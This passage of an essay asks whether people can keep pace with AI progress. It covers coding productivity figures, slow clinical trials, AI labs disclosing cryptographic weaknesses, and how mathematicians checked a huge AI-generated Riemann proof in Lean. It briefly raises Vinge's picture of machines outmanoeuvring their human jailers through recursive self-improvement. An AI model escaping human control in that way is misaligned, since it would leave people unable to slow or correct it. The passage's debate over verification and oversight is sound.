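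So far, the difficulty in keeping pace comes mainly from rivalry between companies and countries. Unlike Vinge's jailers, people do not yet face machines that outmanoeuvre them by thinking faster. They have done very little to slow development, but in this sense they are still able to do so. Full recursive self-improvement could change that. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet improve itself in this way but might be able to in the near future.

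### Adapting

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much activity as before. Downloads did not rise to match.

One explanation is that organisations have not adapted to faster coding. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it, and persuade people to use it. Another is that much of the extra activity was not worth releasing. The figures fit both explanations, and either way the pace of coding greatly overstates the change users have to deal with. Slow organisations may even protect the public from change that would otherwise come too fast.

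Clinical trials similarly slow progress in medicine. Sanders reports that in September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a new trial a lung disease drug it had created with generative AI. The company plans to include 320 patients over 52 weeks. Altman himself acknowledged that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data are limited.

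Slow adaptation is more dangerous when people have to respond to a threat. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. They had passed their findings to the American government, whose agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Replacing cryptography across banks, governments and old equipment can take many years, but an attacker could exploit a serious weakness as soon as he knew how. The early disclosure gives institutions some time to respond, though they might not have that time after another discovery.

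Organisations are therefore adapting more slowly than AI output is growing. They still function, though, and in software and medicine the lag has so far mostly delayed benefits.

### Do people need to follow the work themselves?

Long before AI, people relied on work they could not follow. Mathematicians use the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large class of symmetries. Its original proof, by roughly a hundred authors, fills about 15,000 pages, and few people, if any, have read all of it. On this view, the Riemann proof is only a larger example of a familiar division of labour.

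The comparison is fair for any single mathematician but weaker for mathematicians as a group. Each part of the classification had an author who understood it, but when Alpöge released the Riemann proof, it had parts that no one understood. It is unclear how large those parts were. Jay reports that the final argument needed only 6.6 per cent of the original code. Much of the rest translated established mathematics, which experts already knew, into Lean for the first time.

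Better tools also let people manage more, and in 2026 many of those tools were AI systems. Claude shortened the Riemann proof about 230-fold in five days, and other models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours. If such systems count as ordinary tools, people kept pace much better than the 17 million lines suggest. But the human-pace definition then sets too low a standard for keeping pace, since people would meet it for anything an AI explained to them.

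A reasonable compromise is to count a tool if people can check what it does. Lean's checkers pass this test, because different people wrote them and two come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. An AI's summary of an argument passes only if a reader can compare it with the original. Otherwise, the reader might never notice if the summary left out the crucial idea.

A growing backlog of AI proofs would be better evidence that people can no longer keep pace than a delay of a few years in understanding one proof, which may be only temporary. If mathematicians can work through four major AI proofs a year and AI produces three, they will eventually understand them all. If AI produces twelve a year, they will have 40 left after five years, and the backlog will keep growing unless they find faster ways to learn. Nobody yet knows how many major proofs a year mathematicians can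 absorb with the new tools.
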